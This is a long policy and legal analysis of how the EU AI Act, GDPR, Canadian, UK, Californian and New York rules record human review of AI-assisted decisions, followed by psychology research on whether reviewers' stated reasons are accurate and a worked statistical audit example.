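The Act used to require every provider and deployer to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among staff. Since the 2026 amendment, they have had to take measures to support it, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Lewis Silkin expects organisations to document their training programmes in response, rather than certify individuals, but points out that the stricter duty for overseers of high-risk systems remains. An attendance list from a general AI course would be weak evidence under Article 26, because it would not show that a hiring manager can recognise a garbled transcript.

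Some deployers must also assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. Article 27 applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The assessment must describe how the deployer will implement human oversight and what it will do if a risk materialises, including how it will handle complaints. The assessment is a role record, and the deployer must update it when the facts change.

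The deployer sends the completed Article 27 assessment to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. Public authorities must also put a summary of the findings in the EU database. Since the 2026 amendment, deployers may refer to a data protection impact assessment instead of repeating its contents, which saves work but may mean the reader needs a second document. An ordinary private employer that uses a hiring tool does not have to carry out the Article 27 assessment, although recruitment is a high-risk use.

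Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can also request any documentation that organisations create or maintain under the Act. For example, an equality body might do so when investigating whether a hiring tool disadvantages non-native speakers. The 2024 text let these bodies request documents directly. The European Parliament and Council have since routed such requests through the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay, but the bodies keep any powers they have under other laws. An employer that keeps reviewers' notes voluntarily might argue that the notes are not created or maintained "under this Regulation" and so fall outside this power.

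### Records of single cases

The Act comes closest to requiring a case record for remote biometric identification, in which a system recognises people at a distance, usually by comparing faces with a database. Article 14 forbids the deployer to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Article 12 requires the system to be able to log when each use started and ended, which database it searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result.

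The log names the reviewers but need not show what each one looked at, how long they took or why they agreed. If the second reviewer simply trusted the first, the log might not show it.

EU or national law can exempt some of the most likely users, those in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, from the two-person rule where it considers the rule disproportionate. Article 12 refers to that rule to define who must be named in the log, so it is unclear whose name should appear when the rule no longer applies.

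Article 26 separately covers the use of such systems on material recorded earlier, for example when police search old camera footage for a suspect. The police generally need authorisation from a court or a similar authority, at the latest within 48 hours. They must document each use in the police file, and regulators may ask to see that entry, apart from sensitive operational data. The police may not base a decision that harms someone legally on the system's output alone. However, the Act does not specify what officers must write about the other evidence or how they weighed it, and without such a note it would be hard to show that they had relied on more than the match.

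Article 86 is the main provision for people affected by a decision, and lets them obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. It covers most stand-alone high-risk systems. It applies when a deployer's decision based on the system's output has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the rights the ICO describes for UK jobseekers, this right does not depend on showing that no real person took part in the decision.

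A good explanation to a rejected applicant might include the tool's rating of 38% and the fact that a manager watched the video and found no evidence of experience in planning shifts. But the employer writes it only when someone asks. By then, the manager may have reviewed hundreds of other applicants, and Article 86 does not require notes from the time of the decision. It also does not expressly entitle the applicant to know who the reviewer was, what material they opened, or whether they had the authority to decide otherwise. The article does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, as data protection law partly does for automated decisions.

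It is unclear when people can start using Article 86. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, and Article 86 is in a later chapter, so the general starting date of 2 August 2026 should apply. But the article covers only "high-risk" systems, and the rules for classifying them are in one of the postponed sections, so a deployer could argue that no system is legally high-risk before December 2027. If the earlier date is right, applicants already have a right to an explanation, more than a year before employers have to keep the logs that would help them give one.

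Together, these provisions would fill in little of the seven-field case record. The provider documents the system's version, but the general logging rule does not expressly require each decision to be linked to that version. Only logs for remote biometric identification must show the time of use. No provision requires a record of what was on the reviewer's screen, the reviewer's own initial judgement, or the reason for agreeing with or overriding the system.

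One explanation is that the European Parliament and Council modelled the Act on product safety law, in which a manufacturer shows that a product meets certain requirements before selling it, and a hiring manager's reasoning is not part of the product. Legislators could also reasonably leave reasons to the laws that already govern hiring, policing or benefits, because the need for reasons varies between these areas. But the Act relies on human oversight to limit the risks that remain after its other requirements are met, and it gives regulators little evidence of whether oversight does so in individual cases.

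### The unfinished standards

A technical standard could settle some of these questions, such as whether a log has to include overrides. Once the European Commission publishes a reference to a standard, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the corresponding requirements of the Act. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a standard for logging, transparency and human oversight, numbered prEN 18229.

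The drafters originally put logging, transparency and human oversight together in Part 1 of prEN 18229, and the catalogue of Serbia's standards institute, ISS, describes it that way. They have since divided it. The May 2026 draft of prEN 18229-1, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists transparency as Part 2. Human oversight is now Part 3, and the public enquiry on that draft ends on 7 October 2026, according to the German standards body's entry for it, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

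Part 1 is further along but still a draft. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that it had reached the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment on the text. A related international standard on AI logging had reached its final draft but was also unfinished.

Dividing the work makes each document more manageable, but an override falls under both logging and human oversight, so the drafters of each part could assume that the other part covers it, as the overseers in the hiring case might. According to the catalogue descriptions, the standard is also mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. Even a thorough version may therefore give an employer limited help with what its own reviewers should write.

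### Canada's directive

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019 and has amended since, governs decisions rather than products. It covers federal departments that use software to make administrative decisions or to assist the officials who make them. Because it is an internal government policy, it does not apply to private employers or lenders.

Before using a system, a department must complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a long questionnaire whose score places the system on one of four levels according to how serious and how reversible its effects could be. Systems on the two lower levels may make decisions without direct human involvement. On the two higher levels, a human must make the final decision, and the process must include specific points where people can intervene.

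The department must publish the results of the assessment. Some of the questions are about case records, covering whether staff will be able to override the system, whether the department will log overrides, and whether the audit trail will show who the authorised decision-maker is and which version of the system was running. Answering "yes" earns points that can reduce the system's impact score. A department can answer "no" and still go ahead, but anyone can then read that it does not plan to log overrides. The EU's technical documentation may contain similar information, but only authorities and certifiers see it.

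The directive also requires departments to explain individual decisions, and the duty grows with the level of impact. At the higher levels, the department must send an explanation with any decision that denies a benefit or service, whether or not the person asks for one. The explanation should cover the system's role, the criteria, the output and the main factors behind the decision. Because officials must write it when they decide, they have less opportunity to reconstruct the reasons afterwards than an employer answering a request under Article 86.

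Even so, the department's explanation only has to justify the outcome. The department need not disclose that the official first leaned the other way or spent only a minute on the file. The directive ties reasons much more closely to the decision than the AI Act does, but it does not require a full account of the review.

### Senior managers in UK finance

Financial regulators in the United Kingdom require firms to record what their senior managers are responsible for. The requirement is part of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms. A firm needs a regulator's approval to appoint someone to a senior management role, and its application must include a statement of responsibilities setting out what that person will manage. If the responsibilities change significantly, the firm must submit a revised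 statement.

Banks, insurers and some of the larger firms must also keep a management responsibilities map. It describes reporting lines and shows how individual responsibilities fit together, so a regulator can look for gaps and overlaps. If a bank uses AI to assess loan applications, for instance, the map and the statements should show which executive is responsible for that part of the business.

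These documents are a practical answer to what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. The firm has to allocate responsibility before anything goes wrong, when nobody yet knows who will want to avoid it. If the firm breaks a rule in a senior manager's area, the regulator can take action against that manager personally if it can show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

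The records go to the regulators, and firms do not have to publish them. A customer refused a bank loan can find the names of senior managers on a public register but cannot read their statements there. The statements also contain little about the staff who review individual applications. In a few areas, the regime does cover staff below senior managers. For example, firms must assess whether staff who approve or monitor trading algorithms are fit for that work. But the regime has no general form for recording a reviewer's decision.

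Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, had questioned reliance on a "human in the loop". This is a person who takes part in individual decisions, typically by checking an output before it takes effect. The executives suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important.

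The case for this is good where the volume is high. Nobody can carefully examine every payment a bank's software screens for fraud, and automation bias weakens the checks that people do make. A senior manager can order tests, limit what the system may do, or withdraw it, which an employee with a queue of alerts usually cannot. The case is weaker outside finance, because most employers have no regulator that approves their managers and can penalise them personally.

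Knowing who is accountable overall also does not establish what happened to an individual customer. In the Uber case, naming the executive in charge of fraud prevention would not have supplied the evidence the company lacked. Senior managers who may have to defend the steps they took also have a reason to want case records, which can show whether reviewers followed the policy.

The duties compare as follows. "None" means that the rule does not itself require that kind of record.

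| Duty | Role record | Case record | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Annex IV | Provider's assessment of the oversight needed | None | National authorities and notified bodies |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Oversight measures in the instructions for use | None | Deployer; the public, for most uses |
| AI Act, Article 12, all high-risk systems | None | Automatic log, with no express duty to include the reviewer's decision | Provider or deployer, whichever controls it; authorities on request |
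| AI Act, Article 12, remote biometric identification | None | Time of use, database, matched input and names of verifiers | Provider or deployer, whichever controls it; authorities on request |
| AI Act, Article 26, assigning overseers | Competent people with authority, but no prescribed document | None | Authorities, if they investigate |
| AI Act, Article 26, biometric searches of recorded material | None | Entry in the police file for each use | Market surveillance and data protection authorities |
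| AI Act, Article 27 | Description of how the deployer implements oversight | None | Market surveillance authority; the public sees a summary from public authorities |
| AI Act, Article 86 | None | Explanation on request | Person affected |
| Canada, impact assessment | Planned human involvement, including whether staff will log overrides | None | The public |
| Canada, explanation | None | System's role and principal factors in the decision | Person affected |
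| UK, statement of responsibilities | What one senior manager is responsible for | None | Financial regulators |
| UK, responsibilities map | Reporting lines and division of responsibilities | None | Financial regulators |

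## When does claimed human review exempt an organisation from a rule?

Some laws apply only where no human has taken a real part in a decision or a publication. This gives an organisation a reason to describe the human's role generously, and it usually writes the description itself. The AI Act's high-risk rules offer no such exemption, and a deployer that assigns an overseer must still meet all its other duties.

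### Unlabelled text under the AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the AI Act has required deployers to label AI-generated or AI-altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They may leave the label off if a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing the text and it has gone through human review or editorial control.

The rule applies to much more than newspapers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), issued in July, give as examples a weather service's storm warning on social media and a listed company's report to investors. The maximum fine is the same as for a breach of Article 26, so a deployer that does not want to use the label has good reason to claim the exemption.

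The standard for review is demanding on paper. According to the European Commission, at least one person with relevant knowledge and professional judgement must deliberately examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check its facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor has the authority to approve, alter or reject the text on substantive grounds, and uses it. Spell-checking, automated review, cursory approval and the mere existence of an editorial policy do not count. If one AI system writes an article, another edits it and a human only corrects the grammar, the publisher must label it. The exemption also lapses if an AI system makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off.

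These guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what Article 50(4) means. But national authorities will probably use them as a starting point.

### What signatories have to document

The guidelines define review but do not prescribe a record of it. The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which six independent experts wrote and the Commission published in June 2026, describes one. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues ask signatories that rely on the exemption to keep a policy containing the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, and an overview of the organisational measures and staff that ensure adequate review before publication. Signatories do not have to document individual reviews. Media companies already subject to editorial standards and media regulation may apply their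 existing procedures.

The code therefore calls for a record of the reviewer's role but not of individual cases. This is hard to reconcile with the guidelines, under which a policy alone never counts as review.

Suppose a chain of clinics publishes 40 AI-written articles a week about vaccination. Its policy names the medical director as the responsible editor and assigns two nurses to check the facts. One article gives the wrong dose. The clinics can produce the policy, the director's name and the nurses' job descriptions, all of which the code requires. But they may have no record of whether either nurse read that article, and the exemption in Article 50(4) depends on whether that particular text was reviewed.

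An authority could investigate anyway, by interviewing the nurses or requesting emails, but it has less reason to look closely at a signatory. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have assessed the code as adequate. Under the guidelines, authorities should concentrate on whether signatories follow the code. Deployers that have not signed have to demonstrate compliance by other means and can expect more requests for information. They should also compare their own measures with those in the code, so they too may come to keep the modest record it describes.

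Readers cannot tell whether an unlabelled article was written by a human, by an AI system with a careful editor, or by an AI system whose output nobody read. The deployer must make public the name and contact details of the responsible person, so readers at least know where to complain.

### What the drafters dropped

The code originally asked for more. The table shows what each version required of a deployer that wanted to leave off the label.

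| Element | First draft, December 2025 | Second draft, March 2026 | Final code, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, role and contact details of the responsible person or company | Required | Required | Required |
| Overview of measures and staff | Required | Required | Required |
| Documentation showing that texts went through review | Required | Required | Policies only; no record of individual reviews |
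| Date of review and approval | Required | Dropped | Dropped |
| Reference to the approved version | Required | Dropped | Dropped |
| Media companies may rely on existing procedures | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |

The European Commission's first draft, *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025), described its requirements as "minimal documentation" and accepted a file name or web address as enough to identify the approved version. Even so, the lawyers Belitz and Hembt, in *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, read it as effectively requiring a documented editorial workflow, not just an assertion that somebody had reviewed the text. The Commission's second draft, released in March, no longer required the date or the version, but the documentation still had to show that the texts had been reviewed. The June code removed that requirement too.

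The Swedish Union of Journalists and Norwegian Union of Journalists objected to the first draft on press freedom grounds. In *Safeguarding Editorial Independence in the AI Act* (2026), they argued that requiring extra paperwork for the exemption would allow indirect government oversight of editorial decisions. Editors in both countries already carry legal responsibility for what they publish and follow binding press ethics, so the unions saw less need for regulation there than elsewhere. They wanted a presumption that certain media outlets with legal responsibility exercise editorial control.

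The other reason was the burden of compliance. The European Commission explained in *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) that the new version was simpler, gave signatories more flexibility and reduced this burden.

The press freedom argument is serious, but it supports an exception for the press, which the final code contains. It does not explain why a chain of clinics or a listed company should be exempt from the same duty. The case for exempting them rests on cost, which seems small for these two items because most publishing software already stores the date of approval and earlier versions of a page.

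A date and a version number would have helped show whether the review came before publication and whether an AI system rewrote the text after approval. Both questions matter under the guidelines, and the second is hard to answer without a reference to the approved version. These details would not have shown that anybody read the text, since an editor who approves everything unread also generates them. A deployer may still record them voluntarily, and a cautious one probably will.

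Media companies can benefit twice from claiming human review. Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act gives them some protection when a very large online platform wants to suspend their content, including advance notice and a chance to reply. To qualify, they must declare, among other things, that they do not publish AI-generated content without human review. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *The DSA, the EMFA and the AI content conundrum* points out that a company making this declaration in effect also claims the exemption from labelling.

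### Decisions based "solely" on automated processing

Human involvement has been decisive in data protection law for much longer. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may take such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with that person, the law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. The person is also entitled to safeguards, which must include the chance to obtain human intervention and contest the outcome if the organisation relies on a contract or consent.

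Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a human takes a real part in refusing a loan, the article does not restrict the refusal, although the rest of the GDPR still applies. The Article 29 Working Party, which brought together the EU's data protection authorities, warned in *Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* (2018) that an organisation cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. It said the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision. It also advised organisations to record in their data protection impact assessments how far humans are involved and at what stage.

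The Uber drivers' case shows that the outcome can depend on what evidence of human review a court demands. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's account of its review procedure, so the drivers lost on this point. Two years later the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard much the same account but asked what the employees had actually done, and three of the four drivers won. One reason was that Uber had not made clear what qualifications or level of knowledge the employees had.

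The appeal court put the burden of explanation on Uber, the party that had the evidence. A driver cannot prove that an employee in a distant office merely clicked a button without reviewing the case, but Uber could have kept notes. If other courts follow this approach, organisations that rely on human involvement will have a reason to keep case records even where no law expressly requires them.

The financial stakes have also grown. *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026), an article from a training firm, reports that the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for fully automated decisions about drivers, after a complaint that began with 171 drivers in France. The authority found that Uber had broken the ban on such decisions and failed to tell drivers about them. These two failures easily occur together, because a company that regards its decisions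 as human has no reason to tell people that software made them. Uber is appealing, and says that people are now involved in these decisions and that drivers can challenge a deactivation.

Hennis also warns companies that buy their software that the supplier cannot provide the human involvement. The supplier can document how a tool works, but its paperwork does not show whether anyone at the buying company looked at the output before acting on it.

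Sometimes the human works for a different organisation from the one that produced the score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to repay their debts. A person refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lenders made the decisions.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case said a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice wanted to prevent SCHUFA, which calculated the score, from escaping Article 22 because the bank had refused the loan, when the bank usually could not explain the score because it had not calculated it.

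The ruling makes it harder for a lender to avoid the rule by pointing to a loan officer's review. By the same reasoning, a company that supplies a hiring tool might be taking automated decisions itself if its customers nearly always reject applicants with low ratings. But somebody has to establish how strongly the customers rely on the ratings. The best evidence would be how often the customers' staff depart from the ratings, and applicants do not have those figures.

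### Definitions in the United Kingdom and California

The United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers may make regulations on what counts as meaningful. In the meantime, the detail comes from the ICO's test of influence, authority and attention.

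The same Act loosened the restriction itself. Organisations may now leave most decisions with significant effects to software, provided they tell the people concerned and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter rules remain for sensitive data, such as health information. An employer therefore gains less by overstating its reviewers' role than it would under the GDPR, but doing so still lets it avoid the safeguards. The ICO's findings on recruitment suggest that employers can also overstate this role unintentionally.

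California has written the conditions into the definition. Its privacy agency adopted regulations in 2025 on automated decision-making technology, which businesses must follow from January 2027 when they use it for significant decisions about matters such as jobs, loans or housing. The regulations cover technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, and the latter means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. For a human to count as involved, that person must:

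- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output, along with any other information relevant to the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The hiring manager in the ICO's example, who glances at red applicants and rejects them, would fail the second condition. A manager who reads the answers and the CV would probably meet all three. In that case the tool falls outside the regulations, and the employer does not have to give applicants the special notice, the chance to opt out or the explanation that would otherwise be required.

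An earlier Californian draft also covered technology that substantially facilitated a human decision, for example by producing a score that the decision-maker used as a key factor. A careful manager who relied heavily on the score would still have had to tell applicants about it. In the final version, whether the rule applies depends on the quality of the review. This rewards businesses that review properly, but it makes an applicant's right to learn about the tool depend on facts inside the business that the applicant cannot see.

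### Hiring tools in New York City

The best evidence of what happens when organisations decide for themselves whether a rule covers them comes from New York City. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, applies to tools that score, classify or recommend candidates for a job or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias by sex, race and ethnicity within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

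The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion. The city's rules define this narrowly, as relying on the output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement. If a manager treats a score of 38% as one of several equally weighted considerations, the employer needs no audit. Few employers measure how much weight their managers give to a score, and some may avoid doing so because they suspect that managers rely on it heavily.

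Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested how the law worked by having 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites as a job applicant would. Only 18 employers had published an audit, and 13 had posted the notice to candidates.

The study found no audit on the websites of more than nine in ten employers, but these employers were not necessarily breaking the law. An employer without an audit might not use such a tool, might use one but let its managers decide freely, in which case the law does not apply, or might be in breach. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because finding nothing on a website does not show whether the employer has complied.

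Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio divides one group's rate of selection, or of high scores, by the most successful group's rate, and American employment lawyers often treat a figure below 0.8 as a warning sign. The tools may have been fair, but Wright and colleagues point out that employers' discretion could also explain the pattern. An employer with a bad result can decide that its managers don't rely on the tool enough for the law to apply, and then publish nothing.

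An authority with the power to demand records could resolve some of this, but the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, made little progress. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the New York State Comptroller reported that the department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance at the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. The auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and three-quarters never reached the department.

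The gap between one and 17 suggests that the department did not look very hard, though "potential" is an important qualification. To confirm a breach, an investigator would still have to establish how much a company's managers relied on the score. Complaints are also a poor way to find such cases, because a candidate who never received a notice may not know that a tool was used.

The city could make silence easier to interpret by requiring any employer that uses a scoring tool without an audit to publish its reason, for example that a manager reads every application and gives the score no more weight than the CV. Some employers would write this even if it were false. But the department could check this specific statement against the employer's case records, and a false one would be riskier than publishing nothing.

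## Do a reviewer's stated reasons show what decided the case?

People can be honest and still be wrong about why they made a decision. This matters for New York City's hiring law, because whether it covers an employer depends on how much weight managers give to a tool's score. Asking the managers relies on their own account of their reasons, as does a "reason" field that reviewers fill in after every decision. Psychologists have tested the accuracy of such accounts since the 1970s, and it seems to depend on the kind of decision and on when and how somebody asks.

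### Explaining a choice afterwards

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which 52 shoppers looked at four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, yet people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. No one gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

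The same article reports a study by Nisbett and Bellows that is closer to a hiring manager's work. Participants read a long file on a woman applying to be a counsellor in a crisis centre. The researchers varied whether the file described her as attractive, as having excellent academic credentials, as having spilt coffee over the interviewer's desk, or as having been in a serious car accident. They also varied whether participants expected to meet her. Participants then judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was, and said how far each of these five factors had influenced each judgement.

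The researchers calculated each fact's real effect by comparing participants who had seen it with those who had not. For the judgement of intelligence, the reported effects correlated almost perfectly with the real ones, at 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The correlations were 0.11 for flexibility, 0.14 for sympathy and −0.31 for likeability. People who never saw the file and only guessed how such facts would influence them were about as accurate as those who had read it.

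Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a decision by applying a general theory about what usually causes such decisions, rather than from memory of how they reached it. The explanation is correct when the theory happens to fit. On this view, a manager who writes "strong qualifications" is probably right, because people generally know that qualifications influence hiring. But the manager might write the same thing if the applicant's warm manner had decided the case.

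The article acknowledges that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that the hidden influence was often only one cause among several, so the reason a person gave could have been the more important one. Participants in the job study also each saw only one version of the file, so they could not observe the difference the researchers were measuring. Critics later reanalysed that study's data and concluded that the participants did have some access to what had influenced them.

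### Choice blindness

These experiments compare groups, so they can't show that any particular person gave a false reason. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to show this. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to give the participant the photograph they had rejected, then asked them why they had chosen it.

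Participants immediately noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%). Even counting everything participants said later, the researchers estimated that no more than 26% were noticed. Some explanations fitted only the face the participant had rejected, as when someone who picked a blonde woman says they liked her dark hair. Raters who did not know which photographs had been swapped found these explanations just as confident, detailed and emotional as the genuine ones.

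The researchers called this choice blindness, but many participants may have seen more than they admitted. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) reports an experiment in which 41 people chose between photographs on a computer, which swapped eight of their choices. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. When the experimenters later revealed the trick and asked which pictures were wrong, participants identified 84% of the swaps, with few false alarms. Their pupils also widened at swapped pictures, including many they had let pass. Of the ten people who never objected, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight admitted giving reasons for choices they had not made.

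A second experiment, with 23 people and photographs of faces, gave this explanation less support. Participants could later identify only 29% of the swaps they had let pass, so some people probably miss the change when the pictures are hard to remember. Deference seems to matter too. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) found that people were more likely to report a mismatch when the experimenter seemed unreliable.

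A reviewer who notices that a decision has been switched but says nothing is hardly more reassuring to people who rely on case records than one who doesn't notice. For example, a clerical error might turn a manager's "invite" into "reject", and months later the employer might ask the manager to explain the rejection. The manager may have forgotten the applicant, or may vaguely remember liking them but assume that the system is right. Either way, the employer could receive a confident reason for a decision that nobody made. The case record described earlier would expose the error because it has a field for the reviewer's own first view.

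### When people report accurately

The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied to Nisbett and Wilson in the 1980s that researchers had often asked the wrong question at the wrong time. In their account, people who think aloud during a task can accurately report what they are attending to, because they only have to voice each thought as it comes. People who are asked afterwards why they did something may have to infer the answer. If they never paid attention to what influenced them, as with the position of the stockings, they have no memory of it to report.

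An employer could apply this by recording a few reviewers as they think aloud. The recording might show that a manager gave up on a garbled transcript, turned to the video and changed their mind only when the rating appeared. It would not reveal an influence the manager never noticed, such as an accent that made a good answer sound hesitant. In ordinary cases, reviewers should write down their reasons when they decide, and a reason written for a complaint six months later deserves less trust.

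Even reports made after a task can be accurate. In 2025 Morris, Carlson and colleagues, in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to make 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch, each with nine attributes, such as a home's size or the amount of traffic nearby. The participants then reported how much weight they had given to each attribute. The average correlation between these reports and the weights the researchers estimated from the choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes, and their average prediction was 0.44.

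Morris and colleagues checked whether participants were merely applying common sense, as Nisbett and Wilson would expect, by showing each person's choices to an observer who was paid for accuracy. The observers did clearly worse than the participants, so people seem to know something about their own choices that an outsider can't work out from watching them.

These results offer a hiring manager only limited reassurance. The participants knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose, and most people are willing to admit that they want a bigger kitchen. Accuracy also ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. None of the researchers' many measures, including questionnaires about self-insight, predicted who would be accurate, so an employer cannot simply trust the reviewers who seem most self-aware.

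Farber (2026), in a student thesis on food choices, found a much poorer result. Only 12.9% of 471 participants named the attribute that mattered most in their choices, while random guessing among the nine attributes would give about 11%. But each participant made just 27 choices, very few for estimating nine weights, so some of the mismatch may come from errors in the estimates rather than in what people said.

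### Inferring criteria from decisions

Researchers who doubt a person's stated criteria can estimate the criteria from that person's decisions, a method called judgement analysis. They collect many of the person's decisions and list the facts of each case that might have mattered, known as cues. They then fit a rule that reproduces as many of the decisions as possible, and test it on decisions they held back. Finally, they compare the cues in the rule with those the person says are important.

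The rule can take several forms. The most familiar one gives each cue a weight and adds them up:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here each *x* is a cue, such as years of experience, and each *w* is its weight. The reviewer approves any case whose score exceeds some threshold, so a strong point can make up for a weak one. Another form, the matching heuristic, checks a few cues in order and stops at the first that counts against the person being judged, however good the rest of the file is. If none does, the decision is favourable.

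*Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way* (Dhami, 2001) used both kinds of rule to study English magistrates, most of whom are unpaid and not legally trained. When a criminal case is adjourned, they decide whether to release the defendant on bail, with or without conditions, or keep them in custody. Dhami gave magistrates hypothetical cases and also observed real hearings in two courts. The matching heuristic predicted their decisions better than adding up cues did. According to that heuristic, the magistrates used little of the available information and based their decisions on a single cue. Some relied on cues that the law on bail mentions, and others on "extra-legal" cues, which the magistrates did not report as influential.

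The magistrates were also less consistent than they thought. More than 80 of them, from 44 courts, decided 27 hypothetical cases, and seven of these again with only the name changed, according to The Independent's *JPs inconsistent on bail decisions erratic*. Two-thirds decided at least one case differently the second time, although they were highly confident in their decisions. No fixed set of criteria, stated or inferred, can explain both decisions.

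Professionals sometimes describe their criteria accurately. *Simply criminal* reports a study that applied the matching heuristic to burglars' judgements of whether a house was occupied. Most burglars correctly named the cue that mattered most in their judgements, typically a vehicle outside. Their answers to an open question also fitted their decisions better than their ratings did. This modestly supports letting reviewers write a sentence in the reason field instead of ticking boxes.

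An inferred rule is also open to doubt. Dhami's 2003 result favoured the matching heuristic, but Leiser and Schatzberg (2008), in *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions*, could not reproduce it with 639 traffic court files. If two rules predict a reviewer's decisions about equally well, an auditor may be unable to say whether the reviewer weighs everything up or stops at the first bad fact. Cues that usually occur together cause a similar problem. If most applicants with poor references also have little experience, an auditor cannot tell from past decisions which of the two put the reviewer off.

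### A worked example

An auditor with a narrower question can use simpler arithmetic. Suppose a reviewer says that gaps in an applicant's employment history do not matter. The auditor finds 100 of the reviewer's past files with a gap, and matches each to a file without one that has similar qualifications and experience and is for the same job. The reviewer approved 42 of the files with a gap and 61 of those without. (All the figures are invented.)

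The difference is 61% − 42% = 19 percentage points. To judge whether it might be due to chance, the auditor calculates its standard error, which measures how much such a difference would typically vary from one set of files to another:

√(0.42 × 0.58 / 100 + 0.61 × 0.39 / 100) ≈ 0.069, or 6.9 percentage points

The difference is about 2.7 times its standard error. If gaps had no effect, a difference this large would appear in fewer than one in a hundred such comparisons. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 33 points, so the auditor can be fairly sure there is a difference but not of its size.

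This formula treats the two groups as independent, but the auditor matched the files in pairs. A more exact calculation uses the pairs in which the reviewer approved only one file. For example, if the reviewer approved only the file without a gap in 25 pairs and only the file with a gap in six, the standard error falls to about 5.2 points.

If the auditor matched the files on everything else that mattered, the result is good evidence that the reviewer's statement does not describe how the reviewer decided. The statement could still be true if applicants with gaps more often had out-of-date certificates and the auditor overlooked this. The reviewer may also have been sincere, since Dhami's magistrates and Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers presumably believed what they said. If the auditor had tested 20 characteristics, at least one might well have looked significant by chance.

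We can infer much less from the figures about any one applicant. The reviewer approved 42 of the 100 applicants with gaps and rejected 58. If the matched files are a fair guide, the reviewer would have approved 61 of the 100 if none of them had a gap, which is 19 more. At least 19 of the 58 were therefore rejected because of the gap. If a gap never helped anybody, the number is exactly 19, or about one in three of those rejected. But the reviewer might sometimes favour people with a gap, perhaps out of respect for those who took time off to care for a parent. In that case, more than 19 must have been rejected because of the gap to produce the same totals. The number could be as high as 58, and the figures don't show which applicants were affected.

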